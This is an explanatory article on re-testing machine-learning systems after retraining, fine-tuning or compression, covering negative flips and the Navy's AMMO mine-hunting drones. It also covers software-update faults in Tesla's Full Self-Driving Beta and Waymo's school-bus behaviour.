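# Rapid re-testing of AI systems after retraining or adaptation in the field

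## What changes when a working AI system is retrained

Re-testing an AI system means checking, after someone has changed a system already in use, whether it still does what earlier tests showed it could do. Most organisations that deploy a machine-learning model later change it. For example, when a hospital starts to admit a different kind of patient, or an enemy repaints its trucks, engineers may train the model further and release a new version. The existing test results describe the old version, so it is uncertain how much of that evidence applies to the new one, and there may be only days or hours to find out.

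A model of this kind is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. To produce an answer, a program puts an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, through a chain of multiplications and additions that use these weights. Training sets the weights automatically. A computer runs the model on examples, measures how wrong the answers are, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

A model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use, but the data it meets can change over time. This change, called drift, can lower the system's performance even if nobody touches the system. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) separates two kinds. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same, as when a lender that used to serve homeowners begins to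 get applications from students. Software can often detect this without newly labelled data. In concept drift, the right answer for a given input changes, as when a recession causes borrowers who used to repay to default. Correcting for concept drift usually takes newly labelled examples, which are costly.

The standard response to either is to retrain. *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023), a chapter in a National Academies report on how the US Air Force should test AI, describes a cycle of training, use and retraining that continues for as long as the model is in service. Each cycle produces a new version, which someone has to evaluate before deployment.

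### Test, evaluation, verification and validation

Practitioners call this checking test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). It produces evidence about whether a system works as specified and suits its purpose. The National Academies' *Introduction* (2023) to the same report cites David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses for the view that TEVV "produces the evidence that completes the needed assurance arguments", which are the arguments that the system is good enough to use.

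An example from *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) helps distinguish testing, evaluation, verification and validation. A finance department uses a text-reading model to extract company names from expense receipts, then compares the names with a blacklist of known fakes, such as "G00gle llc." spelled with two zeros. To test the model, engineers run it on a batch of receipts and record the output. To evaluate it, they compare that output with what they expected and judge whether it is good enough. To verify it, they check it against its written specification, such as reading 98% of characters correctly. To validate it, they find out whether the department catches the fraud when using it on real receipts.

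Now the engineers retrain the reader on a larger and messier collection of handwriting. Overall accuracy goes up, so the new version passes verification by a wider margin and would look like an improvement to anyone who re-ran only the accuracy check. But the new data often has the digit 0 labelled as the letter O. The reader now turns "G00gle llc." into "Google llc.", which is not on any blacklist, so the fake receipt is accepted.

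The US Air Force has long split its testing roughly into verification and validation. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies report on the Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes developmental testing as establishing that a system meets its technical specifications, and operational testing as establishing that representative crews can carry out a mission with it under realistic conditions. An aircraft passes both, in that order, before entering service. The report concludes that this sequence worked well for some 70 years of weapon systems but fails for AI, where a new version may arrive before the old one has finished testing.

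### Five ways to change a model

"Update" can refer to many different changes to a model. Afdideh and colleagues sort 48 techniques for changing an existing model by what each alters, why, with what data and for how long, as well as by how much of the model it affects and what type of model it suits. Five broad kinds of change matter most for re-testing.

| Change | What it alters | How long it lasts |
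|---|---|---|
| Retraining: new or additional data, same task | Potentially every weight | Until the next version |
| Fine-tuning: further training on a smaller dataset, to change the task or behaviour | All the weights, some layers, or a small add-on module | Until the next version |
| Compression for small hardware | The number of weights or the precision of each | As long as the compressed copy is in use |
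| Changed instructions | The text or documents that accompany each input; no weights | One session, or until someone edits the standing text |
| Learning during use | Usually part of the model, from the data it meets in service | Builds up over time, or fades after the session |

Engineers use "fine-tuning" both for adjusting every weight in a model and for adding a small module that they can later remove, so a tester who hears only that a supplier has fine-tuned a model learns little about what changed. Compression is easy to overlook because the task and the training data stay the same, but the compressed copy on a small device has different weights from the model the engineers tested on their server. New instructions can also change what a language model does without changing its weights.

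The effort that goes into a change is not a reliable guide to how much it alters a system's behaviour. European Commission guidelines for general-purpose AI use a threshold of one third of the original training computation when they deal with modified models. Hacker and Holweg object, as Afdideh and colleagues report, that direct edits to a model's stored knowledge need almost no computation and can still change its behaviour substantially.

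An AI system that learns during use is hard to test because it keeps changing, so any result describes an earlier version. Such systems are still uncommon. According to the National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023), most models do not learn by themselves in the field; engineers train and test them before deploying them. If someone does retrain a model in the field, the committee wrote, regression testing is required. This means repeating earlier tests after a change to check that what worked before still works.

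### Why a local repair can have distant effects

Programmers ran regression tests long before machine learning, and with ordinary code they can narrow down what to re-test. Someone who fixes a faulty function can search for every place that calls it. This search can miss things, but code that never uses the repaired function will usually run exactly as before.

A neural network offers no such boundary. At each step of ordinary training the computer works out, for every weight *w*, how the total error *L* would respond to a small change in that weight, and moves the weight a little way downhill:

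*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Suppose a team adds 500 pictures of trucks in fog because the model handles fog badly. The weights that process fog also process clear daylight. A step that lowers the error on fog therefore moves numbers on which the daylight answers depend too. If the training data still contains plenty of daylight pictures, the error on daylight will stay low on average. The average, though, is all that the procedure protects. As Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, point out, the usual measure of error depends on the correct answer and on the new model's confidence in it. The old model's answers appear nowhere in the formula, so training has no reason to preserve the ones that were right.

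Most of the answers a system got right before retraining usually stay right afterward, but nobody knows beforehand which ones will, so no part of the old evidence can be assumed to still hold.

Even a very small change in training can alter which cases a model gets wrong. Srivastava and colleagues trained a very simple model to classify credit risks, then trained it again on identical data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. Over 25 such pairs, both models averaged 70.5% accuracy. But on average the second model got wrong 5.5% of the cases that the first had got right, or about 75 of the 1,973 people in the test set.

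Large image classifiers behave the same way. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two copies of one network that differed only in their random starting weights. Both scored 78.3% on the same standard set of photographs, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If each copy was right on half of those, replacing one with the other would change about 5.2% of all answers from right to wrong without improving overall accuracy.

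### What the average hides

Yan and colleagues use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old version gets right and the new version gets wrong. Total scores can hide these cases. In a made-up example, a team tests both models on 1,000 held-out images, meaning images that the developers never used in training. The old model classifies 900 correctly and the new one 920. The images fall into four groups, depending on whether each model classified them correctly.

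| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 850 | 50 |
| **Old model wrong** | 70 | 30 |

The new model corrects 70 of the old model's mistakes and makes 50 that the old one did not. A report that accuracy rose from 90% to 92% is true but omits both numbers. A reader cannot work them out from the totals, because 900 and 920 correct answers out of 1,000 are compatible with any number of negative flips (images the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) from 0 to 80. Finding the 50 requires running both versions on the same set and comparing the results image by image.

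Researchers measure the damage in different ways. Yan and colleagues divide the flips by all cases, which gives a negative flip rate of 5%. Others divide by the cases the old model had right, 50 out of 900, which gives 5.6%. Srivastava and colleagues report the share of those correct answers that survive, here 94.4%, which is almost exactly what they measured after changing only the random numbers. They also count how many of the new model's errors the old model also made. In the example, that is 30 out of 80, so the other 50 errors are new.

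New errors are worse than old ones for people who have learned where the old model fails. Suppose an operator knows from months of work that all the model's mistakes come at dusk. In a batch of 1,000 images, she checks the 300 taken at dusk and accepts the model's output on the 700 taken in daylight. With the old model, she catches all 100 mistakes. The update fixes 70 of those mistakes but adds 50 new ones, all in daylight images, which she doesn't check. The model's accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, while the team's falls from 100% to 95%. This is a worst case, but the model's accuracy figures alone don't rule it out.

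Bansal and colleagues give a similar example of a doctor who uses a system to predict which patients will return to hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and she has found that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with one that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients, and she has no way of knowing this.

They also tested the idea in a game. Paid online workers labelled objects as defective or not, with advice from an AI named Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents and accepting bad advice cost 16. Players could also have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. Always accepting Marvin's advice therefore earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16), and players made money only by learning where Marvin failed, for instance on blue squares. After 75 of the 150 rounds, some players received an update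 that raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Scores rose when the update only shrank the old area of failure, but players whose update introduced new kinds of mistakes did worse than those who received no update, because they had to learn Marvin's weaknesses again. The game was a simplified task in which failures followed a neat rule and players could not become experts, so the size of the effect will not carry over to a hospital ward, though its direction probably will.

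Software can rely on an old model just as a person can. The finance department's blacklist, for example, worked because the first reader could tell a zero from an O, but nobody had written that dependence down.

### Attempts to prevent or predict negative flips

The 2019 and 2020 papers made a familiar software engineering concern measurable in learned models. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, trace the idea back to work on "predictive churn" by Milani Fard and others in 2016.

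One remedy is to change the training formula to discourage these flips. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty that applies only to cases the old model got right and grows with the new model's error on them. Yan and colleagues train the new model to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the cases the old one got right. With the same type of network and the same data, their method cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate barely moved (30.29% against 30.47%). Averaging the answers of many networks lowered the flip rate to 1.70%, but few services would have the computing power to do this.

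Those figures come from the mildest kind of update. When the new version must also recognise new categories, each old category has less room before its boundary meets the next. Ricci and colleagues found a negative flip rate of 9.15% on the old categories of a large image set without precautions. Their method, which biases training in favour of the old categories, lowered the rate to 6.09% with about the same overall error, but that is still high for a technique designed specifically to prevent negative flips.

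Language models show the same pattern across real releases. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied successive versions of small open models, including Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma. Five updates within the same family raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points, but on a set of 500 programming exercises, each of these new versions failed 17 to 40 that the older version had solved. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, one new version answered the howler monkey, where the older version had answered the blue whale.

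Sheng and Lu examined whether any signal available at the moment of use can predict a flip, which would avoid much of the testing. On multiple-choice questions, ranking answers by the new model's confidence marked a flipped answer as riskier than a sound one more than 80% of the time, but only among questions the old model was known to have answered correctly. A deployed system rarely has that knowledge, and without it the figure fell to about 60%, where 50% is chance. No other signal worked across all tasks and updates. They also tried sending the riskiest tenth of requests back to the old model. This gave a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, in only one of the three cases they single out, because the old model also makes errors that the new one has fixed. These results show no sign of a shortcut that would replace running both versions on known cases, though the exact numbers deserve some caution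 because the models were small by current standards and the programming sets were small too.

Researchers have begun to cap the negative flip rate that a change to a system may cause. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) applies such a cap to a system that answers questions about images and gains the ability to decline. The threshold for declining depends on how many questions the system used to answer correctly but would now decline, measured on held-out images.

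### The stale model and the untested one

Some organisations leave a working model alone. Yan and colleagues observe that firms update trained models only sporadically, even though better ones keep appearing, because any regression may break the software downstream. But the National Academies committee treated it as certain that deployed models will run into conditions missing from their training data. The operator of a drifting system can therefore keep a model whose failures she can at least observe, or retrain it and risk failures nobody has looked for. Retraining on fresh data may not improve the model either. The data may be mislabelled, like the handwriting in the finance example, or an opponent may have tampered with it, and fine-tuning can change behaviour that nobody meant to change.

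For military systems that perform mission-critical or safety-critical tasks, the committee wanted every substantive update to undergo an operational test, or "mini-OT", before fielding. This test could take place in a realistic simulation. The committee expected the amount of testing to depend on the scope of the change and later versions to need less than early ones. It also wanted testers to try the new model under both the previous conditions and the newly observed ones. Research on negative flips supports this last demand most strongly. Matching the amount of testing to the scope of the change is difficult, because a new random starting point is enough to turn one correct answer in twenty into an error. A count of flips on a fixed test set measures scope better than the engineers' description of what they meant to change, but deciding how many cases the set needs is a separate problem.

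Part of the re-testing can be done quickly. The committee reported that one developer on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applies image recognition to drone video, had cut the time needed to evaluate a model from months to hours. The developer's system compared models on withheld test data. Such tools measured a model's accuracy in isolation, leaving out the crew and the rest of the machinery, where the doctor and the finance department had problems. Operational units, which would have to do the remaining work, had neither the equipment nor the trained people to monitor, retrain and re-certify a model, and many forward bases lack the data connection to send the job home.

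If an update proves faulty, the operator can return to the previous version, which is called rollback. This requires a saved copy of that version. Keeping one is routine for a retrained model but easy to neglect for a model that learns during use. Rollback stops the new errors at once, but it also restores the model whose drift prompted the update, and that drift has continued in the meantime.

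## Navy mine-hunting drones retrained in days instead of months

The National Academies committee wrote in 2023 that operational units had neither the equipment nor the people to retrain a model. The US Navy was already working on a way to do this for underwater drones that find mines. In autumn 2022, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, had reached agreements with five software companies for what became Project AMMO. According to ExecutiveBiz, a trade news site, they were Arize AI, Domino Data Lab, Fiddler AI, Latent AI and Weights & Biases. These companies supply the tools to track a model, retrain it, shrink it for a small computer, send it to a drone and monitor its performance. Other contractors, including Northrop Grumman and SeeByte, develop the models that recognise mines.

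The drones carry side-scan sonar, which sends pulses of sound to both sides and builds a picture of the seabed from the echoes. An object on the bottom appears as a bright shape with a shadow behind it. A recognition model picks out the shapes that look like mines, and sailors review the images. In a 2024 Bloomberg report carried by gCaptain, DIU officials said the models had halved the time needed to search the ocean floor for mines. Missions needed 10 fewer sailors and ended two days sooner.

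### Why the models go stale

The seabed causes most of the trouble in recognising mines. Guerneve, Loizou and colleagues write in *Terrain characterisation for online adaptability of automated sonar processing* (2024) that recognition gets worse quickly outside easy terrain, because strong seabed textures either look like objects or hide them. Marine growth and currents also change the mine's appearance. According to a Navy call for research proposals, *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, existing algorithms were designed for uniform seabeds with little marine life and are poor at telling targets from clutter in coastal waters.

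A new seabed causes covariate shift, meaning the images change but the same objects still count as mines. An enemy can also lay a type of mine that is missing from the training data, or one shaped like objects that analysts previously labelled as debris. The model then needs newly labelled examples, however well it performs on the new terrain.

Speed matters because a model that takes six months to update is little help against a minefield laid last week. Part of the old delay was unrelated to machine learning. Domino Data Lab's *Mean time to effect* (2026) explains that the Navy had tied updates of the recognition software to the vehicles' maintenance schedule, and that the project separated the two.

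### The 2023 exercise

The Navy tried the tools in autumn 2023 at an exercise called an Integrated Battle Problem. Commander Eli Ford, of the Navy office responsible for underwater explosive disposal, said the teams collected sensor data there, trained new models on a wider range of threats and returned them to the operators. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports a 97% cut in the time needed to update a model.

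The companies' own figures differ. Domino Data Lab's *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino* separates deployment from retraining, and Latent AI publishes two conflicting speed-up figures.

| Whose figure | What it covers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy and DIU, in Defense Daily | Updating a model | 6 months | A few days |
| Nick Ksiazek of DIU, in gCaptain | Deploying a model | 6 months | Less than a week |
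| Domino Data Lab | Deploying a model to drones | 6 months | 6 days |
| Domino Data Lab | Retraining for new threats | 12 months | 6 days |
| Latent AI | Updating a model | 6 months | A few days (97% less), but also "18x" |

Six days is 97% less than six months, so Domino's deployment figure fits the official one. An 18-fold reduction from six months would leave about ten days, a 94% cut. DIU and the companies do not say when the measured period starts or whether it includes time spent evaluating the new model.

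### Collecting, labelling and retraining

Each update begins with sonar data from the drone. The sensor's settings and the software between the sensor and the model both affect that data, so an engineer can mistake a change in either for a change in the sea. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which mobile devices gave conflicting classifications for 14 to 17% of images, with differences in image compression and processing contributing substantially. A team can check for this by putting one recorded sonar run through both the drone's software and the shore computers and comparing the results. The drone's heading also affects the data. Guerneve and colleagues found that the difficulty of a seabed depends on the angle of view, and that a full picture takes two passes at right angles.

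Labelling can be quick. *Similarity-based data mining for online domain adaptation of a sonar ATR system* (De Bodinat, Guerneve and colleagues, 2020) estimates that an experienced operator needs ten seconds per image, or between 8 and 35 minutes for a mission of 50 to 200 images. Labelling mistakes are a bigger worry than the time it takes. If the operator takes a half-buried mine for a rock, the new model learns to ignore such mines, and this will be scored as correct in any test that uses the same operator's labels. A second analyst who labels a sample independently would catch some of these errors. Sending a diver or a camera to look at the object would catch more, but takes longer.

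The same researchers, most of them at SeeByte, ran a simulation that shows how retraining on fresh data can make a model worse. They generated 160 underwater environments with different seabeds and levels of noise, and placed cones, cylinders and wedges in a fifth of the images. They trained a model on 49 of the easier environments, sent it on simulated missions and retrained it after every ten images. They measured its performance by mean average precision, a score out of 100 that rises as the model finds more of the objects and falls with false alarms.

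Retraining on only the ten latest images raised the score by 2.2 points, from 81.3, on missions over one kind of seabed. It lowered the score by 4 points, from 80.5, on missions where the seabed kept changing, presumably because the model had adapted to ground the drone had already left. Mixing in an equal number of randomly chosen images from the original training set turned that loss into a gain of 3.6 points. Choosing old and new images whose texture resembled the current seabed raised the gain to 5.3 points.

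No public source links AMMO to this method, and the objects and seabeds were artificial. But a drone that moves between seas is in much the same situation as one on a mixed mission, so its new model needs to be tested on the old seabeds as well as the new one.

### Evaluating the new version

Images from one survey share a seabed, a sonar and often the weather. If a team sets aside a random tenth of them for testing, it tests the model on seabed much like the seabed it trained on. Moore, Hurt and Malof (2026), in *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery*, avoid this by using data from three places, training on two and testing on the third, with each place serving as the test set in turn. A team in a hurry will usually have fresh data from only one new place, which can show how the model performs there but not how it will perform at the next site.

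One of the two measures scores each model at the confidence threshold that turns out to best balance missed targets against false alarms. This is a fair way to compare designs, but the scores need careful interpretation in the field, where a crew has to set the threshold before it knows where the mines are.

The small number of targets is a harder problem. If one image in five contains an object, as de Bodinat and colleagues assume, a mission of 100 images provides about 20 test cases. A model that misses one mine in ten would still find all 20 about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). A perfect score on one mission is therefore weak evidence that the model is reliable, and real minefields may provide fewer cases.

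Guerneve and colleagues describe a way to make more sonar images that contain objects at known positions. Their program estimates the shape of the seabed from a fresh sonar image, places a three-dimensional computer model of an object on it, and calculates the echo and shadow the object would produce. A neural network then adjusts the result to match the look of the particular sonar. The program records where it placed each object, so it can count how many the recognition model finds and how many false alarms the model raises. Repeating this with objects in other positions produces a map of where the model tends to miss them. The process takes between half a second and a minute per image. In a simulated mission, the researchers used the map to send a drone back over the difficult areas.

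The method was designed to measure how hard it is to find mines on a given seabed, but it would also work as a regression test. Engineers could run the old and new models on the same images with the same inserted mines and, within hours, count the negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. They would need a computer model of each mine, so the test could not cover a type that nobody has yet examined. It would also overstate the performance of a recognition model trained on images from the same simulator.

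### Compressing the model for the drone

The model that goes to sea usually differs slightly from the version that passes these tests on shore. Latent AI's part in AMMO is to shrink models so they run on small, low-power processors. One method, quantization, stores numbers at lower precision, typically by rounding each 32-bit value to the nearest of 256 evenly spaced levels.

None of the public material on AMMO measures how this affects mine detection, but recent work on other small computers shows how it can go wrong. *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026) describes a system that measures cucumbers from camera images. Quantizing its whole detector reduced the file from 41.7 to 11.1 megabytes and made it 2.4 times as fast, but the detector then found no cucumbers in any image. Its final layer produced both positions, which ran from 0 to 640, and confidence scores, which ran from 0 to 1. The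 software rounded both to multiples of 7.71, so even a confidence of 0.85 became zero. Leaving the final layer at full precision solved the problem but lost much of the extra speed.

Anyone who ran that detector once would notice the fault, but a smaller loss is easier to miss. In *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction* (2026), the average precision of a model that finds ships in satellite images fell from 86% to 81% after compression and installation. The compressed version gave lower confidence scores to three quarters of the ships that both versions found, so more ships fell below any given threshold. Lowering the threshold recovered most of them but caused more false alarms. A mine-hunting crew that kept the threshold chosen for the shore version could miss mines in the same way.

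Sometimes a model loses accuracy because of a bug introduced when moving it to new hardware, not because of compression. *Embedded Bi-Temporal Building Damage Assessment for On-Board Data Reduction* (2026) reports that one model lost 3.24 points of accuracy on a small board. The loss appeared even at 16-bit precision, where every other model lost less than 0.4 points, and only this model contained a component for aligning two images. The researchers concluded that they had introduced a bug when moving that component to the board, and had not yet fixed it.

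Testing the shore version more thoroughly would reveal none of these faults. The remedy is to build each compressed model on the device that will run it and then measure its accuracy again, as *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) did for fruit detectors. For a drone, this means running recorded sonar with known answers through its onboard computer and comparing the output with the shore version's, image by image. Some of that sonar should come from the new area. *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* (2022) notes that earlier studies found compressed and original models commonly disagree on some inputs, and that it was unclear under which conditions compression preserves performance.

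### Installation and monitoring

The Navy can now send a new model to a drone when it surfaces, without lifting it out of the water. This saves time but removes a chance for a technician to test the drone on a bench. The drone can partly make up for this by checking that the file arrived intact, running the new model on a few stored images and keeping the previous model for rollback. Because drones surface at different times, they will also search the same waters with different versions of the model for a while. Unless the Navy records which version searched which strip, it might have to search everything again if it later finds a fault in one version.

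Two of the companies' tools help detect signs of drift once the model is in use. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Fiddler Labs — AMMO* describes software that detects when incoming images differ from earlier data and helps engineers trace the cause. Arize's tool groups similar images so that developers can spot new kinds of target, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *Arize Ai — AMMO*. Both tools can reveal images that are unfamiliar to the model, but this doesn't show whether the model missed a mine. Sailors discover false alarms when they look at the images the model has flagged, but they will discover missed mines only if someone also reviews a sample of the unflagged images or searches the area again by other means.

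### Iranian mines and the 2026 contract

DIU's contracts with the five firms had a ceiling of $7.5 million in 2024. In April 2025 Domino received $16.5 million to continue the work and, as Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported, to extend it beyond mines. Stone (2026), in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options*, reported for Reuters that in late April 2026 the Navy had awarded Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million. The award came during a fragile ceasefire between the United States and Iran, when President Trump said that the Navy was clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz. The contract expands Domino's role as the "AI backbone" of AMMO. The software combines data from side-scan sonar, cameras and other sensors, and lets the Navy monitor models in the field, identify failures and send out corrections.

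Thomas Robinson, Domino's chief operating officer, told Reuters that if drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic had to hunt Iranian mines in Hormuz, the Navy could be ready in a week instead of a year. A Navy spokesman had no immediate comment. Robinson's example assumes that someone already has labelled sonar images of Iranian mines or can make convincing ones. Software for managing models cannot supply those images by itself. The example also leaves open whether the retrained drones would still recognise Russian mines when they returned to the Baltic.

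Robinson's example shows the best argument for a quick update. The old model's test results come from the Baltic, so nobody knows how it would perform in the Gulf, and keeping it would also be risky. It makes sense to compare both versions on sonar from the Gulf.

### What is public about the testing

The public accounts from DIU, the Navy's officers and the companies contain no figures for missed mines or false alarms, before or after an update, and no information on who approves a retrained model or what score it must reach. In its catalogue entry for the compression tool, *Latent AI — AMMO*, DIU promises "minimal accuracy loss" without giving a number. Commodore Shaun Lieb, who commanded the task force involved, said his team could update models quickly "while simultaneously remaining confident in their performance", but gave no measurements.

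The record includes one formal test, Government Acceptance Testing. Fiddler AI reports that its monitoring tool passed all three phases, which covered whether the software worked, was secure and deployed automatically. These results are evidence about the tool, which could pass all three phases and still deliver a model that overlooks a particular mine.

The Navy may well test every model and keep the results secret, since an enemy could use published miss rates for each type of mine to choose which ones to lay. But the six days and the 97% measure only the speed of the process, so an outsider cannot infer from them that the new model finds at least as many mines as the old one.

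Despite this secrecy, the Navy has published targets for a separate contest for commercial mine-hunting systems, which it ran with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) in 2026. Under the rules in DIU's *MCM Modernization Prize Challenge*, systems that search for mines on the seabed should preferably classify at least 60% correctly, with a false-alarm probability of at most 40%. The Navy planned to test the systems in waters where it had placed dummy mines. Its timetable allowed nearly five weeks for the sea trials and two more for government analysts to review the results, together about eight times as long as Domino's six-day update.

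## Driving-software updates that caused or left faults

Manufacturers must report safety defects they find in cars on American roads to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, which publishes the reports. Faulty updates to driving software therefore leave a kind of public record that the Navy's mine-hunting project does not. In October 2021 Tesla sent out an update that made some cars brake for no reason, and began replacing it about a day and a half later. In November 2025 the robotaxi company Waymo finished installing a fix for cars that drove past stopped school buses. A year later NHTSA was still trying to find out whether the fix had worked.

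### Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta 10.3

Full Self-Driving Beta was driver-assistance software that steered and braked while a human driver supervised. Tesla had given it to a limited group of owners and updated it wirelessly. The morning after version 10.3 went out, owners began reporting collision warnings and automatic emergency braking when there was nothing to avoid. According to The Drive's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 12,000 Cars After Faulty FSD Beta Update Causes Braking*, this happened constantly to some drivers, even at a safe distance from the car in front.

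Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) gives the sequence by time of day, so the hours below are approximate.

| Time | Hours after release | What Tesla did |
|---|---|---|
| Late Saturday, 23 October | 0 | Released the update |
| Sunday morning | 10 | Received the first reports. Within hours, cancelled the update on cars that had not installed it; on the others, switched off the warnings and emergency braking, went back to an earlier version, or both |
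| Sunday evening | 20 | Reproduced the fault reliably, found the cause and wrote a correction |
| Monday morning | 35 | Finished testing overnight and began to send out the corrected version |
| Tuesday, 26 October | 60 | Decided to file a recall |

The corrected version was 10.3.1, according to the NHTSA summary quoted in FenderBender's *Tesla Recalls 12K Units Over Software Error*. Tesla's first recall filing, on 29 October, covered 11,704 cars, of which only 17 still lacked a corrected version. In December Tesla raised the total to 11,728 and reported that every car had the correction by 12 November. It had received 39 customer reports that were or might be related, and knew of no crashes or injuries.

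The cause was a communication failure between two chips in the car's computer. One chip sleeps to save power while a parked car is in Sentry Mode, which watches for intruders, or Summon Standby Mode, which keeps the car ready to drive to its owner. With the new version, the connection between the chips could fail when that chip woke up. The neural networks that interpret video on that chip then ran less regularly than they should have and sometimes gave nearby vehicles a negative velocity, presumably as if those vehicles were moving backwards towards the car. This could trigger the brakes.

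So the fault was in the software around the learned model. The networks produced the wrong velocities, but Tesla repaired the link between the chips and mentioned no retraining in its report. An engineer who used an office computer to run the old and new networks on stored video, where every frame arrives on time, would probably have found nothing wrong.

A test on the car's own computer could have found the fault. An engineer would put the computer into Sentry Mode, wake it, feed it a recorded drive with other vehicles in view, and check the velocities and braking commands. The test would also have to be repeated for every other mode in which a chip sleeps. Tesla's engineers reproduced the fault reliably within a day of the release, so they could have run such a test before it. Tesla did not explain in its report why its earlier testing missed the problem.

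Tesla reported that in the overnight testing its engineers could no longer reproduce the false braking. This is good evidence that the fault was gone, but little evidence that emergency braking still worked when a driver needed it, because a version that hardly ever braked would also have passed. Engineers could check that by running the new version on recordings of real emergencies in which the old version had braked correctly. They may well have done so that night, but Tesla published no such result.

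### A school-bus rule that stopped working

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and to stay stopped. In autumn 2025, driverless Waymo cars in Austin and Atlanta were slowing or stopping for such buses and then driving past them.

Waymo's November update was supposed to end this behaviour, which an earlier update had at least partly caused. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the driving software already had features to keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. As a result, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and moved the car to clear the road.

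As far as Waymo's account shows, nobody had changed the rule about priority vehicles. The rule had been harmless because of the predictions it received. This dependence was unwritten, like that of the finance department's blacklist on its text reader. Engineers who checked the new predictions in isolation could have found them better than the old ones. Waymo did not say whether the change involved retraining a model.

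The August release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case, in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had folded back. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a media report about a Waymo in Atlanta. That car had come out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped school bus near children getting off, and turned left past the stop arm. In a Reuters story carried by Insurance Journal (2025), a Waymo spokesperson said the company had already made improvements and would add more in its next release.

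Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October. On 30 October a safety committee approved a hotfix, a correction released outside the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The new version keeps the car stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out, even if that means not clearing the way. The same release contained other changes to behaviour around school buses, so outsiders cannot attribute any improvement to a single change. By the time Waymo filed the recall, on 10 December, all 3,067 affected driving systems had the new software.

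Tesla withdrew its faulty version within hours. Waymo kept the August release on the road until the hotfix was ready, more than six weeks after the first known case. Waymo spent part of that time finding the cause, and the earlier release may have had its own faults.

### Violations after the fix

Most of the evidence about what happened next comes from cameras on school buses. Austin ISD, the city's school district, counted 19 violations since the start of the school year in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 20 November. In one, a car drove past a bus moments after a student crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. Five of the violations came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to assure the district that software updates were in place. The district concluded that the updates were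 not working and demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road during school-bus hours.

Some or all of the five cars, however, may still have been running the old software. The videos described in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* cover 19 August to 14 November, and Waymo did not finish installing the hotfix until 17 November. Settling this requires knowing which version each car had at the time, which NHTSA asked for in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

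Incomplete installation cannot explain the later violations. FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* quotes the district's police chief on a 1 December video of a Waymo passing a bus that had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute. Education Week (2026) reported that the district's count of violations had reached 23 by late January.

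| Who counted | Period | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo (citations it linked to the recalled fault) | 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 12 |
| Austin school district | 19 August to 14 November 2025 | 19 |
| Austin school district | Start of school year to late January 2026 | 23 |
| Atlanta public schools | May 2025 to January 2026 | 9 |

The fix seems to have helped in Austin. The district recorded about 1.5 violations a week before it and four in roughly seven weeks of school after it, allowing for holidays. That is a drop of more than half, though the number is small and how much Waymo drove near buses may have changed. The Atlanta count gives reason to doubt that the August release was the only cause. If any of those nine violations happened before 20 August, something else was already wrong.

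At least one later violation had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the regulator, describes it in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The car's software prompted a remote assistant in Michigan, a person who advises the cars from a distance, to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car then drove past the extended stop arms. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus.

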